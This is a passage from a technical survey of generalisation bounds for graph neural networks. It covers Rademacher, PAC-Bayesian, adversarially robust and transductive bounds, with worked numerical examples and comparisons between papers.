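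After L layers, a classifier gives each node a probability ψ(β·h_v), where ψ is the logistic sigmoid and β is a trainable vector. The network averages these probabilities over the nodes and labels the graph 1 if the average exceeds one half. (The paper's readout formula is a sum, but its text and proof use the average.) The network has 2d² + d parameters, regardless of depth.

The margin of a graph is the probability the network gives to the correct label minus the probability it gives to the wrong one. If the average is 0.8 and the correct label is 1, the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The margin loss is 1 for a misclassified graph and 0 for a graph whose margin is at least γ, and it decreases linearly in between. With γ = 0.5, a graph with a margin of 0.2 contributes 0.6 to the training loss even though the network classifies it correctly.

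The proof assumes limits on the following quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B_x | Largest length of a node's attribute vector |
| b | Largest absolute value that φ can give in any coordinate |
| C_φ, C_ρ, C_g | Lipschitz constants of φ, ρ and g: the largest factor by which each can increase the distance between two inputs |
| B₁, B₂ | Largest spectral norms of W₁ and W₂ |
| B_β | Largest length of β |

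All three functions must also map zero to zero. Tanh meets every condition, with b = 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 1. ReLU has the same Lipschitz constant but no finite b. The product C = C_ρC_gC_φB₂, which Garg and colleagues call the percolation complexity, limits how much one layer can magnify a change in a single neighbour's vector.

### From graphs to trees

The vector of a node after L layers depends only on its computation tree. The tree starts with the node as its root and adds all of each node's neighbours as its children until there are L levels. On the ethanol path of carbon, carbon and oxygen, the outer carbon's tree for L = 3 has the middle carbon as the root's only child. The middle carbon has two children, the oxygen and the outer carbon again. An atom can appear several times because messages also travel back along the edges they arrived on.

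The network's output for a graph is therefore an average over trees. Drawing a node at random and applying the network to its tree gives, on average, the output for the whole graph. Write f_θ for the function that takes a tree to its root's probability when the parameters are θ, and draw one tree t_j at random from each training graph. With random signs ε_j, as in the definition of Rademacher complexity,

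$$\sup_\theta\sum_{j=1}^m\varepsilon_j\,\mathbb E\big[f_\theta(t_j)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb E\Big[\sup_\theta\sum_{j=1}^m\varepsilon_jf_\theta(t_j)\Big].$$

On the left, a single choice of parameters has to match the signs on average over all draws of the trees. On the right, we can choose new parameters for each draw, which cannot make the match worse. So the complexity of the network on m graphs is at most its expected complexity on m trees.

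This step removes the dependence on the graph size n. A protein with thousands of atoms contributes one tree, just as ethanol does, and the size of that tree depends on the node degrees and the number of layers.

### Comparing two sets of weights

The next step shows that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the output. Apply the network to the same tree with weights (W₁, W₂) and with weights (W₁′, W₂′), and let η_L be the distance between the two vectors at the root. The vectors differ for three reasons. W₁ and W₁′ act differently on the root's attributes, W₂ and W₂′ act differently on the incoming message, and the message itself differs because the weights have also changed further down the tree. Adding the three effects gives

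$$\eta_L\le C_\phi B_x\|W_1-W_1'\|+C_\phi\bar R\,\|W_2-W_2'\|+C\Delta\,\eta_{L-1}.$$

Here R̄ is an upper limit on the length of a message. The factor CΔ arises because up to Δ children each pass on a difference of at most η_{L−1}, and the layer magnifies each of them by at most C. Applying the inequality again at each level down to the leaves gives

$$\eta_L\le M\big(B_x\|W_1-W_1'\|+\bar R\,\|W_2-W_2'\|\big),\qquad M=C_\phi\,\frac{(C\Delta)^L-1}{C\Delta-1}.$$

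The fraction is a geometric series, 1 + CΔ + (CΔ)² + … + (CΔ)^(L−1). When C = 1, it equals the number of nodes in a tree where every non-leaf node has Δ children. Each node uses the altered weights once and contributes to the difference at the root. For other values of C, a node k levels below the root contributes C^k to the sum.

Vasileiou and colleagues give a slightly different update, which uses the node's previous vector instead of x_v. In that version, a node would also carry over the difference in its own vector, and the factor per layer would be CΔ + C_φB₁.

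Two more quantities complete the calculation. A message adds up to Δ vectors, and there are two ways to limit the length of each. The bounded activation keeps it below b√d, and the recursion keeps it below B₁B_xM. Taking the smaller limit gives

$$\bar R=C_\rho C_g\Delta\,\min\{b\sqrt d,\;B_1B_xM\},\qquad Z=C_\phi\big(B_1B_x+B_2\bar R\big),$$

where Z is a limit on the length of the root's vector. If β changes to β′ as well, the probability at the root changes by at most Z‖β − β′‖ + B_βη_L.

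### Covering the weights

Networks with similar parameters now give similar probabilities on every tree, so a finite grid of parameter settings can stand in for the whole class. To represent every network to within an error of ε, the grid needs at most

$$\Big(1+\frac{6B_\beta\max\{Z,\;M\sqrt d\,\max\{B_xB_1,\bar RB_2\}\}}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{2d^2+d}$$

settings. The exponent is the number of parameters. Depth affects only the expression in brackets, and the bound on Rademacher complexity depends on the logarithm of the number of settings, so even a large M does limited damage here.

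For a single value of ε, one could apply Massart's lemma to the grid and add ε for the rounding error. Dudley's entropy integral combines grids of every fineness and gives a better result. A lemma of Talagrand then accounts for the margin loss, which can increase the complexity by at most a factor of 1/γ because its slope is never steeper than that. The empirical Rademacher complexity of the networks, with the margin loss included, is at most

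$$\frac{4}{\gamma m}+\frac{24\,d\,B_\beta Z}{\gamma\sqrt m}\sqrt{3\log Q},\qquad Q=24B_\beta\sqrt m\,\max\big\{Z,\;M\sqrt d\,\max\{B_xB_1,\bar RB_2\}\big\}.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error is at most the average margin loss on the training graphs, plus twice this complexity, plus 3√(log(2/δ)/(2m)).

Garg and colleagues remark that one can use the spectral norms of the trained matrices for B₁ and B₂ instead of fixing these limits in advance. Strictly, the limits must not depend on the data, but applying the theorem to a grid of possible limits solves this problem and adds only a small logarithmic term.

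### The three regimes of depth

How the bound grows with depth depends on whether CΔ is below, equal to or above 1. The table gives the value of the geometric series for one example of each case, along with the rates Garg and colleagues derive for a bounded activation, which leave out logarithms and treat the norms as constants. The last column is the bound Chen, Li and Zhao proved in 2019 for recurrent networks on sequences of length L, where the norm of the recurrent weight matrix replaces CΔ.

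| CΔ | Series, L = 3 | Series, L = 6 | GNN bound | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 (here ½) | 1.75 | 1.97 | dΔ/(γ√m) | d/(γ√m) |
| Equal to 1 | 3 | 6 | dΔL/(γ√m) | dL/(γ√m) |
| Above 1 (here 4) | 21 | 1,365 | dΔ√(dL)/(γ√m) | d√(dL)/(γ√m) |

The two columns of rates differ only by the factor Δ. A sequence is a tree in which every node has one child, so a recurrent network is the case Δ = 1. In the 2020 bounds, the number of layers replaces the sequence's length, as the number of nodes did in the VC bounds of 2018.

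When CΔ is below 1, the series never exceeds 1/(1 − CΔ), so extra layers add almost nothing to the bound. This is the contraction condition of the original GNN of 2009, which the earlier ethanol example met with CΔ = ½. The table's rate is slightly loose here, because C_φB₂R̄ is at most CΔ·B₁B_xM, which keeps Z below C_φB₁B_x/(1 − CΔ) with no separate factor of Δ. The same calculation removes Δ from the second row, where every level of the tree contributes equally and the series equals L.

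When CΔ is above 1, the series grows exponentially with L, but the GNN bound in the table grows only as √L because the activation is bounded. This limits every vector to a length of b√d at any depth, so the series remains only inside log Q, where (CΔ)^L becomes L log(CΔ).

As an example, suppose a network has tanh activation and width 64, the molecules have Δ = 4, and all the norms and Lipschitz constants are 1, so that CΔ = 4. With 10,000 training graphs and γ = 0.5, the complexity term of the bound is about 14,200 for three layers and 15,900 for six. Doubling the depth adds only 12 per cent, but both values are far above 1. Bringing the three-layer term below 1 would require about three trillion training graphs.

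When φ is ReLU, b is infinite and the series also enters the bound through Z, which is outside the logarithm. The term is then about 37,700 for three layers and 2.9 million for six.

A small change to the proof would prevent most of this growth. The factor B_βZ comes from the range used for the margin in Dudley's integral, but a margin is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. If B_βZ is replaced by 1, depth, degree and the weight norms appear only inside log Q, and the ReLU network's terms become 443 and 539. The remaining bound is close to a count of parameters, since the factor d is roughly the square root of their number.

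Counting the networks that a computer can store still gives a much smaller bound, though it is also vacuous. This network has 8,256 parameters, and at 32 bits each the formula for finite classes gives a bound of 3.0 on the same 10,000 graphs, for any depth, degree or graph size.

### Whether the comparison with the VC bound is fair

Garg and colleagues convert the 2018 result into a generalisation gap of order d³n/√m. Without the superfluous Δ, their own bound is of order d/√m when CΔ is below 1. When CΔ is above 1, it is of order Δd√(dL)/√m. If the network also has as many layers as its width, this becomes Δd²/√m, which is still a lower power of d than in the VC-based gap. Removing the dependence on graph size matters even more. If molecules double in size but their atoms keep the same number of bonds, the VC-based gap doubles and the Rademacher bound does not change.

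These rates, however, treat the norms and the margin as constants, while the VC bound holds for weights of any size and requires no margin. Norms can depend on width, because a d × d matrix with independent random entries of typical size s has a spectral norm of about 2s√d. If the entries stay the same size as the network gets wider, B₂ and C both grow with √d. Training can increase the norms further.

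Liao, Urtasun and Zemel (2020), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Networks*, calculated the Rademacher bound for trained networks to compare it with their own bound, which depends slightly less strongly on degree. The networks had width 128, with ReLU for φ and tanh for ρ and g. CΔ was greater than 1 on every dataset, so the favourable regime never occurred. On PROTEINS, a dataset of protein graphs, the Rademacher bound was about 130,000 with one message-passing layer and 28 billion with three. On COLLAB, a collection of social networks, it rose from 1.7 billion to about 7 × 10¹⁷.

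They also trained networks with one to seven message-passing layers on random graphs of 100 nodes. On average, each additional layer multiplied the bound by about 130 on the sparsest set of graphs, which had a maximum degree of 25, and by about 450 on the densest, which had a maximum degree of 87. These factors are roughly proportional to the maximum degrees, as one would expect if each layer contributes a factor of CΔ and the norm of W₂ is about 5 in both cases.

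The proof works with somewhat smaller values for these networks. Liao and colleagues set b to infinity because ReLU is unbounded, but the tanh in ρ already limits every message to a length of √d. Using that limit for R̄ would move the series back inside the logarithm.

Replacing n by Δ helps only if the degrees are much smaller than the graphs. The largest graph in PROTEINS has 620 nodes and the maximum degree is 25, so the gain there is large. In the three social-network datasets that Liao and colleagues used, the numbers are almost the same:

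| Dataset | Largest number of nodes | Maximum degree |
|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 620 | 25 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 89 | 88 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 136 | 135 |
| COLLAB | 492 | 491 |

In each of the last three, at least one node is a neighbour of every other node, so a bound that grows with Δ also grows with n. Taking the mean over the neighbours instead of the sum would remove this dependence by reducing the factor per layer from CΔ to C, since the average of several differences is no larger than the largest of them. But networks that take the mean can fail to separate graphs that colour refinement separates.

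Averaging over nodes in the readout involves a similar trade-off. It lets the proof replace a graph with one random tree, but it loses the number of nodes. Every node in a five-node cycle without attributes has the same computation tree as every node in a ten-node cycle without attributes, so this network must give both cycles the same label. A sum readout can tell them apart, because the ten-node cycle's total is twice as large.

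With a sum instead of an average, a graph's score is n times larger, and the complexity can increase by the same factor. If all the graphs have the same size, the margins also increase by that factor, which cancels the effect. If the sizes vary, large graphs can determine the range of the scores while small graphs determine the margin, so n reappears in the bound. Many GNNs for graph classification use a sum, including the standard example from the start, so n is absent from the bound partly because of the chosen architecture.

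### Later Rademacher bounds

Garg and colleagues point out that their result also covers folding networks, whose inputs are already trees. They also considered GNNs that number each node's neighbours and can treat each one differently, which lets these networks separate some graphs that ordinary message passing cannot. The tree argument still applies if the tree's edges carry these numbers, and Garg and colleagues found a way to write the ordered messages as a sum. They expected a worse bound because the complexity of this sum rises quickly with the number of neighbours, and they left the full analysis to others.

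The survey by Vasileiou and colleagues includes only one other Rademacher analysis of graph-level prediction that isn't limited to graph convolutional networks, a 2024 analysis of equivariant networks by Karczewski and colleagues. These networks take the positions of atoms as input, and when a molecule rotates, any positions or directions they predict rotate with it.

Ordinary training can stop at suboptimal weights because the error is not a convex function of the weights. *Convexified Message-Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Cohen, Agmon and Shaham, 2026) makes the training problem convex. It replaces the network's nonlinear filters with linear functions of a much larger set of features, defined through a kernel (a function that measures how similar two vectors are), and limits the sum of the singular values of the weight matrix. Gradient descent can then find the best solution in this enlarged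 class of models, which contains the ordinary graph convolutional networks.

Their theorem compares the trained network with the best ordinary network of the same kind. For one hidden layer and two classes, its expected loss is higher by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(n(K+1)\big)\,\sum_{k=0}^{K}\mathbb E\|S_k\|}{m}},$$

where K is the number of steps from which the layer collects information. S_k is an n × n matrix for a randomly drawn graph, and its entries are the similarities between the information that different nodes receive from k steps away.

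Graph size returns here through the logarithm and the spectral norm of S_k. The logarithm grows slowly, but the spectral norm can be anything from about 1, when the nodes all receive very different information, to n, when they all receive the same. For fixed K, the bound can therefore grow as slowly as √(log n) or as fast as √(n log n). The fast growth occurs on graphs whose nodes are all alike, such as a cycle without attributes. A GNN has the least freedom on these graphs, so this part of the bound reflects the method of proof more than the difficulty of learning. Cohen and colleagues apply the result to deeper networks one layer at a time and leave a bound for the whole depth to future work.

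## PAC-Bayesian bounds and the role of graph structure, 2021 to 2026

The Rademacher bound of 2020 covers every network whose weight norms stay below fixed limits. A PAC-Bayesian bound depends instead on how much random noise the trained weights can tolerate. If a network still classifies the training graphs well after small random changes to its weights, we need to specify those weights only roughly, which leaves less room to fit chance features of the sample. Liao and colleagues applied the method to graph neural networks in a paper they circulated in 2020 and published in 2021. Most later work in this line has tried to improve how their bound depends on the graph.

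### The PAC-Bayesian inequality

Choose a probability distribution μ₀ over the weights before seeing the data. After training, choose a second distribution μ, which may depend on the data in any way. The error of μ is the average error of networks whose weights we draw from μ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every μ satisfies

$$\text{expected error of }\mu\;\le\;\text{training error of }\mu+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\mu_0)+\log(2m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}}.$$

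The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much μ differs from μ₀. It is the average, over weights drawn from μ, of the logarithm of how many times more likely those weights are under μ than under μ₀. If μ₀ gives equal probability to N networks and μ puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is log N, and the inequality is almost the same as the earlier bound for finite classes.

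The proof starts with a single fixed network, for which Hoeffding's inequality makes a large gap between expected and training error so unlikely that the average of exp(2(m − 1)·gap²) over samples is at most 2m. The same bound holds after averaging over networks drawn from μ₀, because μ₀ does not depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, the average over μ₀ on the actual sample therefore exceeds 2m/δ with probability at most δ. To move from μ₀ to μ, the proof uses the fact that, for any function F of the weights, the average of F under μ is at most KL(μ‖μ₀) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(F) under μ₀. Setting F = 2(m − 1)·gap² gives the inequality for all μ at once.

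### From noisy weights back to one network

PAC-Bayesian bounds apply to networks with random weights, but engineers use a single trained network. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro extended the bounds to this case for ordinary neural networks in 2017. They take μ₀ to be a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ for every weight, and μ to be the same Gaussian centred at the trained weights w. The divergence is then |w|²/(2σ²), so more noise makes the bound smaller.

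The noise must not change the network's answers, however. The margin of a graph is now the score of its correct class minus the highest other score. Suppose that, with probability above one half, the noise moves no score on any possible graph by as much as γ/4. The margin then moves by less than γ/2, which allows two comparisons:

- If the trained network misclassifies a new graph, its margin there is at most 0, so the noisy network's margin is at most γ/2.
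- If the noisy network has a margin of at most γ/2 on a training graph, the trained network's margin there is at most γ.

Applying the PAC-Bayesian inequality to the noisy network at margin γ/2 therefore limits the error of the trained one:

$$\text{expected error}\;\le\;\text{training margin loss}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\mu_0)+\log(8m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}}.$$

The margin loss is the fraction of training graphs with a margin of at most γ. The factor of 2 before the divergence comes from discarding noise draws that move some score too far. These draws have probability below one half, so removing them at most doubles the divergence, apart from a constant.

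The remaining step is to find the largest σ that meets the condition, and it is the only step that depends on the graph. It requires a bound on how much a change in the weights can change the output.

### Liao and colleagues on graph convolutional networks

A graph convolutional network takes a weighted sum over each node and its neighbours. Layer t computes

$$h_v^{(t)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W_t\sum_{w\in N(v)\cup\{v\}}T_{vw}\,h_w^{(t-1)}\Big),\qquad T_{vw}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(\deg v+1)(\deg w+1)}},$$

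where deg v is the number of neighbours of v. The n × n matrix T, with zeros for pairs that are not adjacent, is called the diffusion matrix. The readout averages the node vectors and multiplies the result by a last matrix. Liao and colleagues count the readout as a layer, so a network with L message-passing layers has l = L + 1 layers in their formulas.

For ordinary networks, the proof tracks the length of a single vector from layer to layer, and ReLU never makes a vector longer. In a GNN the node vectors form a matrix, and ReLU can increase its spectral norm, the natural measure of its size. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has spectral norm 1.41, but after ReLU its rows are (1, 1) and (1, 0) and its spectral norm is 1.62. Liao and colleagues therefore track the longest node vector at each layer, and the largest change in any node's vector.

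The entries in row v of T add up to at most √(deg v + 1), so one layer multiplies the longest vector by at most √(Δ + 1) times the spectral norm of the weights. Let B_x be the largest length of an attribute vector, as before, and let U_k be the change in W_k. If no change exceeds a fraction 1/l of its matrix in spectral norm, the output moves by at most

$$e\,B_x\,(\Delta+1)^{(l-1)/2}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{l}\|W_i\|\Big)\sum_{k=1}^{l}\frac{\|U_k\|}{\|W_k\|}.$$

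The sum adds the layers' relative changes. The constant e is an upper bound on (1 + 1/l)^l, a factor that accounts for each layer's change amplifying the effect of the others.

A d × d matrix of Gaussian noise has a spectral norm of at most σ√(2d log(4ld)) in all l layers at once, with probability at least one half. Setting the resulting movement equal to γ/4 determines σ, and the bound becomes

$$\text{expected error}\le\text{training margin loss}+O\Bigg(\sqrt{\frac{B_x^2\,(\Delta+1)^{l-1}\,l^2\,d\log(ld)\,\Phi+\log(ml/\delta)}{\gamma^2m}}\Bigg),$$

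$$\Phi=\prod_{i=1}^{l}\|W_i\|^2\;\sum_{i=1}^{l}\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|^2}.$$

The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The choice of σ now depends on the trained weights, but μ₀ must not. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number and dividing another by it leaves the output unchanged, so one can give all layers the same spectral norm. It is then enough to consider a grid of possible values for this shared norm, which adds a logarithmic term to the bound.

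A graph with a single node and no edges provides a check on the theorem. In this case Δ = 0, T is the number 1, and the network is an ordinary ReLU network. The degree factor equals 1, and the theorem becomes exactly the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues.

The proof allows very little noise. For example, a network might have three convolutional layers and a readout, width 64, and orthogonal weight matrices, so that every spectral norm is 1. With Δ = 4, B_x = 1, γ = 0.5 and 10,000 training graphs, the constants from the proof give a σ of about 0.000013, roughly a ten-thousandth of the size of a typical weight. The bound is about 7,800, and would be about 700 without the degree factor. Counting the possible settings of the network's 12,416 parameters, at 32 bits each, gives a bound of 3.7.

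### Message passing with shared weights

The second theorem of Liao and colleagues covers the network for which Garg and colleagues proved the Rademacher bound. This network sums messages without normalising them, so each layer can multiply a change by (Δ + 1)C, where C is the percolation complexity introduced earlier. Without self-loops, Δ would suffice in place of Δ + 1. Because the layers share their weights, a geometric series, ξ, replaces the product of norms. This series is the quantity M from the Rademacher proof, with Δ + 1 in place of Δ.

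Rescaling the layers is no longer possible, because a network with tanh does not respond proportionally to larger weights. Liao and colleagues instead build the grid on a combination of the norms, and the complexity term becomes

$$O\Bigg(\sqrt{\frac{B_x^2\,\max\big\{\zeta^{-(l+1)},\,(\lambda\xi)^{(l+1)/l}\big\}^2\,l^2\,d\log(ld)\,|w|^2+\log(m(l+1)/\delta)}{\gamma^2m}}\Bigg).$$

Here ζ is the smallest spectral norm among W₁, W₂ and the readout matrix, λ is the product of the norms of W₁ and the readout, and |w| is the length of the vector of all weights.

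When ξ is large, the bound grows with degree at most as (Δ + 1)^(l−1). The square root in the convolutional case disappears because the sum over neighbours is not normalised. The Rademacher bound, for an unbounded activation, has the same power of the degree and an additional factor of √log((Δ + 1)^(2l−3)), so the improvement in degree dependence is small. For l = 4 and a maximum degree of 491, the extra factor is 5.6.

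The larger apparent improvement is in the dependence on width d, but it is real only when a few directions dominate each weight matrix. The PAC-Bayesian bound has a width factor of √(d log d), against d√(log d) in the Rademacher bound. For a width of 128, these factors are 25 and 282. But the PAC-Bayesian bound also contains |w|, which uses Frobenius norms, whereas the Rademacher bound uses only spectral norms. When all the singular values of a weight matrix are equal, its Frobenius norm is √d times its spectral norm, so both bounds grow as d√(log d).

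The term in ζ makes the PAC-Bayesian bound grow exponentially with depth even for contracting networks. Suppose the activations have Lipschitz constant 1 and (Δ + 1)C is below 1. Then W₂ has a spectral norm below 1/(Δ + 1), so ζ^(−(l+1)) is larger than (Δ + 1)^(l+1). The Rademacher bound, by contrast, hardly grows with depth when CΔ is below 1.

### From maximum degree to the spectral norm

The factor (Δ + 1)^((l−1)/2) treats every layer as if its messages passed through the node with the most neighbours. *Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Ju, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces this factor with the spectral norm of the diffusion matrix T. The network may use different weights in each layer, and T may be the normalised matrix above, the plain adjacency matrix A (1 for each pair of adjacent nodes, 0 elsewhere) or another choice.

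Let s_i limit the spectral norms in layer i and s_i·r_i the Frobenius norms, with all these numbers at least 1. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the nodes' attribute vectors, and let d_i be the width of layer i. For any small ε > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{expected loss}\le(1+\varepsilon)\,\text{training loss}+\sum_{i=1}^{l}\sqrt{\frac{c\,d_i\,\max\big(\|X\|^2\|T\|^{2(l-1)}\big)\,r_i^2\prod_{j=1}^{l}s_j^2}{m}}+O\Big(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m^{3/4}}\Big).$$

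The maximum is over all graphs in the distribution, and c depends on the activations and the loss function, including the largest value the loss can take.

The proof expands the average loss under noise in powers of σ, without a margin condition. The first-order term averages to zero because positive and negative noise are equally likely. The second-order term is ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The trace is large if the loss curves sharply around the trained weights. The divergence contributes a term proportional to ‖W‖_F²/(σ²m). Choosing σ to balance this term against the second-order term gives √(trace·‖W‖_F²/m) for each layer, up to a constant. It remains to show that the trace on the training graphs is close to its average over new graphs, and to bound the trace by ‖X‖²‖T‖^(2(l−1)) times the weight norms.

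This argument requires activations, such as tanh, and losses with smooth second derivatives, so it excludes ReLU. The bound also depends on graph size through ‖X‖, which is √n if all n nodes have the same attribute vector of length 1. Ju and colleagues motivate their theorem with a linear one-layer example in which averaging over the nodes contributes a factor of 1/√n. This factor would cancel the growth in ‖X‖, but the theorem does not retain it.

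How much the spectral norm helps depends on the graph and the normalisation. The table gives the factor per message-passing layer for a star (one centre joined to 99 leaves) and two regular graphs of 100 nodes.

| Factor per layer | Star | Ring | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised T: degree factor √(Δ + 1) | 10 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Normalised T: spectral norm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain sum: degree factor Δ + 1 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
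| Plain sum: spectral norm of A | 9.9 | 2 | 99 |

With normalisation, the spectral norm is 1 on every graph, so the graph adds no factor to the bound at any depth. For plain sums, Ju and colleagues prove that the norm of A lies between √Δ and Δ. On the star, the norm is close to √Δ, so three layers contribute a factor of about 1,000 instead of a million. On a regular graph, it equals Δ, so the only gain comes from the self-loop.

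The spectral norm can also be the worse choice. If each node takes the plain mean over its neighbours, every row of T sums to 1, so tracking the length of the longest node vector gives a factor of 1 per layer. On the star, the spectral norm of T is 9.9, because all 99 leaves copy the centre.

Following the lengths of all node vectors together avoids the choice between the two. In a network of the convolutional form, the lengths after each layer are at most T times the previous lengths, multiplied by the norm of the weights. With an averaging readout, the graph then contributes only the average row sum of T^(l−1), which never exceeds either of the other two factors. This average is at most 1 for the normalised matrix and exactly 1 for the mean. For plain sums, it is the average number of walks of l − 1 steps that start at a node. On the star, it is 196 for three steps, compared with about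 1,000 from the spectral norm. The argument also works for ReLU, which shows that the degree factor in the convolutional theorem comes from the method of proof.

### Topology-aware bounds

Yi (2026), in *Topology-Aware PAC-Bayesian Generalization Analysis for Graph Neural Networks*, changes the shape of the noise added to the weights. Earlier proofs add equal noise to every weight, although the output may react strongly to some changes and hardly at all to others. Yi assigns each layer a sensitivity matrix, which bounds how strongly the output reacts to a change in each direction, and then solves for the noise shape that minimises the divergence. The resulting noise is smaller in the sensitive directions.

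The first of two theorems uses a spatial design of these matrices. For a convolutional network with K classes, it replaces the factors (Δ + 1)^(l−1)·d log(ld) in the 2021 bound by

$$K\cdot\frac1n\big\|T^{\,l-1}\mathbf 1\big\|^2.$$

The second factor is the average squared node value after the diffusion matrix is applied l − 1 times, without any weights, to the vector **1**, which has a 1 for every node. With the normalised matrix, this factor equals 1 on regular graphs and is smaller on irregular ones. On the star of 100 nodes it is 0.76 after three layers, which lowers the bound by 13 per cent. Even this saving disappears if the distribution includes a single ring, because the noise condition has to hold for every possible graph and the factor is 1 on a ring.

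The gain is much larger for networks that average over a node and its neighbours. Their spatial factor is exactly 1 at every depth. The spectral norm of T is about 5 on the star, so a bound based on that norm grows about fivefold with each layer.

The factor K would matter more than either if it held. With two classes, width 64 and four layers, d log(ld) is 355 and K is 2, so the bound would fall by a factor of 13. But the proof of this factor has a gap. The noise has to be harmless on all possible graphs at once, while Yi's sensitivity matrices contain the attributes of one particular graph. Random noise rarely points in the direction that affects a given graph most, so its effect on that graph depends only on the number of outputs. But it will point close to that direction for some of the possible graphs. The proof also drops the higher-order terms of a Taylor expansion. Yi derives a second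 version whose sensitivity matrices do not involve the attributes, but it has d² in place of K. At width 64, d² is 4,096, which is worse than the 355 it was meant to improve. The graph factor does not rely on this step, since the argument with all node lengths gives one at least as small.

The second theorem uses the eigenvalues of T. Large positive eigenvalues correspond to patterns that vary little between neighbours, and negative ones to patterns that alternate. Yi introduces a filter, a function ψ with |ψ(λ)| ≥ |λ| for every eigenvalue λ, and measures how strongly each layer can amplify a filtered signal. The choice ψ(λ) = λ gives the smallest bound, with a graph factor of 1 for the normalised matrix. Yi proposes other filters as diagnostic tools. A large increase in the bound under a filter that favours smooth patterns would signal over-smoothing, in which repeated averaging makes all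 nodes alike. The theorem improves the dependence on width only by removing the logarithm from d log(ld), which can be done more simply because a Gaussian noise matrix typically has a spectral norm of about 2σ√d.

### Adversarial versions

An adversary may alter a graph slightly to make the network misclassify it. In the robust version of the problem, a graph's margin is the smallest margin the adversary can cause, and the bound limits how much higher the loss based on this margin can be on new graphs than on training graphs. This bound is difficult to derive because the adversary's best attack depends on the weights, so adding noise to the weights changes the attacked graph as well as the network.

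Sun and Lin proved such bounds in 2024 for both convolutional and message-passing networks. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) restates the convolutional bound. In this restatement, the adversary may move each node's attribute vector by up to ε and change the edges at will. The bound has the form of the 2021 theorem, with B_x + ε in place of B_x and no degree factor. Yi credits Sun and Lin with showing that this factor was unnecessary. Changing the edges does not increase the bound because the normalised matrix has spectral norm 1 whatever the edges are.

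Liang and colleagues tighten the robust bound for message-passing networks that use the same normalised matrix by extending the method of sensitivity matrices from ordinary networks to graphs under attack. They report that the new bound depends less on the weights' spectral norms and, as in Yi's first theorem, has the number of classes in place of the width. They state the noise condition in the same form as Yi, so the same question arises of whether one draw of noise is harmless on all graphs at once.

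### Growth with depth

Symmetric normalisation in convolutional networks removes the graph's contribution to the bound's exponential growth with depth, as does mean aggregation when the bound uses the spatial factor. Every bound in this group still contains the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms. If each norm is 2, ten layers contribute a factor of 1,024. If all the norms are 1 and the ratios of Frobenius to spectral norm stay fixed, the convolutional bound without its degree factor grows roughly as l^(3/2), where l is the depth.

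In a ReLU network without biases, dividing each weight matrix by its norm divides all the scores, and therefore all the margins, by the product of the norms. The bound depends on that product divided by the margin γ, and this ratio does not change, so the rescaling does not tighten the bound. Growth with depth is modest only if a deep network separates the classes by a wide margin while its norms stay near 1.

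For plain sums the factor ‖A‖^(l−1) remains, and Ju and colleagues prove that an upper bound of their kind cannot avoid it. Their example uses complete graphs with self-loops, linear activations and the logistic loss. For some distribution of the data and some weights within the norm limits, the gap is at least a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\|A\|^{2(l-1)}\prod_{i}s_i^2}{m}}$$

with probability at least 0.1, once m is large enough. On these graphs, however, the network's score is simply n^(l−1) times a linear function of the average attributes. More layers multiply the score, and with it the logistic loss, but they do not change its sign. The classifier gives the same labels at every depth, so the example proves exponential growth for the loss and not for the error rate.

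## Bounds for predicting nodes of a single graph, 2019 to 2026

Many node prediction tasks involve only one graph. Cora, a standard test case, is a network of 2,708 scientific papers joined by 5,429 citations. The task is to predict each paper's topic when the topics of only a few papers, often 140, are known. Bounds for collections of independent graphs do not help. If the whole graph is one example, then m = 1 and the bounds are all vacuous. If each labelled node is an example, the examples are not independent, because their neighbourhoods overlap. In a star, for instance, the centre's attributes enter the computation at every leaf, so one unusual centre can cause errors at all the leaves. Scarselli and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 by assuming that each designated node came with its own independently drawn graph.

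### Random labels on a fixed graph

In the transductive setting, the graph and the attributes are fixed, and the m labelled nodes are chosen at random from the n nodes. The generalisation gap is the error on the other n − m nodes minus the error on the labelled ones. The nodes can depend on one another in any way, but the labelled ones must be chosen at random, so the theory would not cover a citation network in which only the older papers have labels. Its guarantee also does not extend to a second graph.

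The unlabelled nodes take the place of the ghost sample, so the random signs go on all n nodes. Each node v receives a sign ε_v, which is +1 or −1 with probability p each and 0 otherwise. The usual choice is p = m(n − m)/n². If V is the set of output vectors that a class of networks can produce on the graph, its transductive Rademacher complexity is

$$\mathfrak R_{m,n}(V)=\Big(\frac1m+\frac1{n-m}\Big)\,\mathbb E_\varepsilon\Big[\sup_{f\in V}\sum_{v=1}^{n}\varepsilon_v f_v\Big].$$

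A single vector has complexity 0, and the set of all ±1 labellings has complexity 2. Esser, Vankadara and Ghoshdastidar (2021), in *Learning Theory Can (Sometimes) Explain Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, bound the gap by this complexity plus

$$5.05\,\frac{n\sqrt{\min\{m,n-m\}}}{m(n-m)}+0.8\sqrt{\frac{n\log(1/\delta)}{m(n-m)}}.$$

On Cora with 140 labels and δ = 0.05, these two terms alone add up to 0.57. With 100 labels, their sum falls from 1.21 on a graph of 200 nodes to 0.64 on a very large graph, because the test error averages over more nodes.

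### VC dimension and the rank of the graph operator

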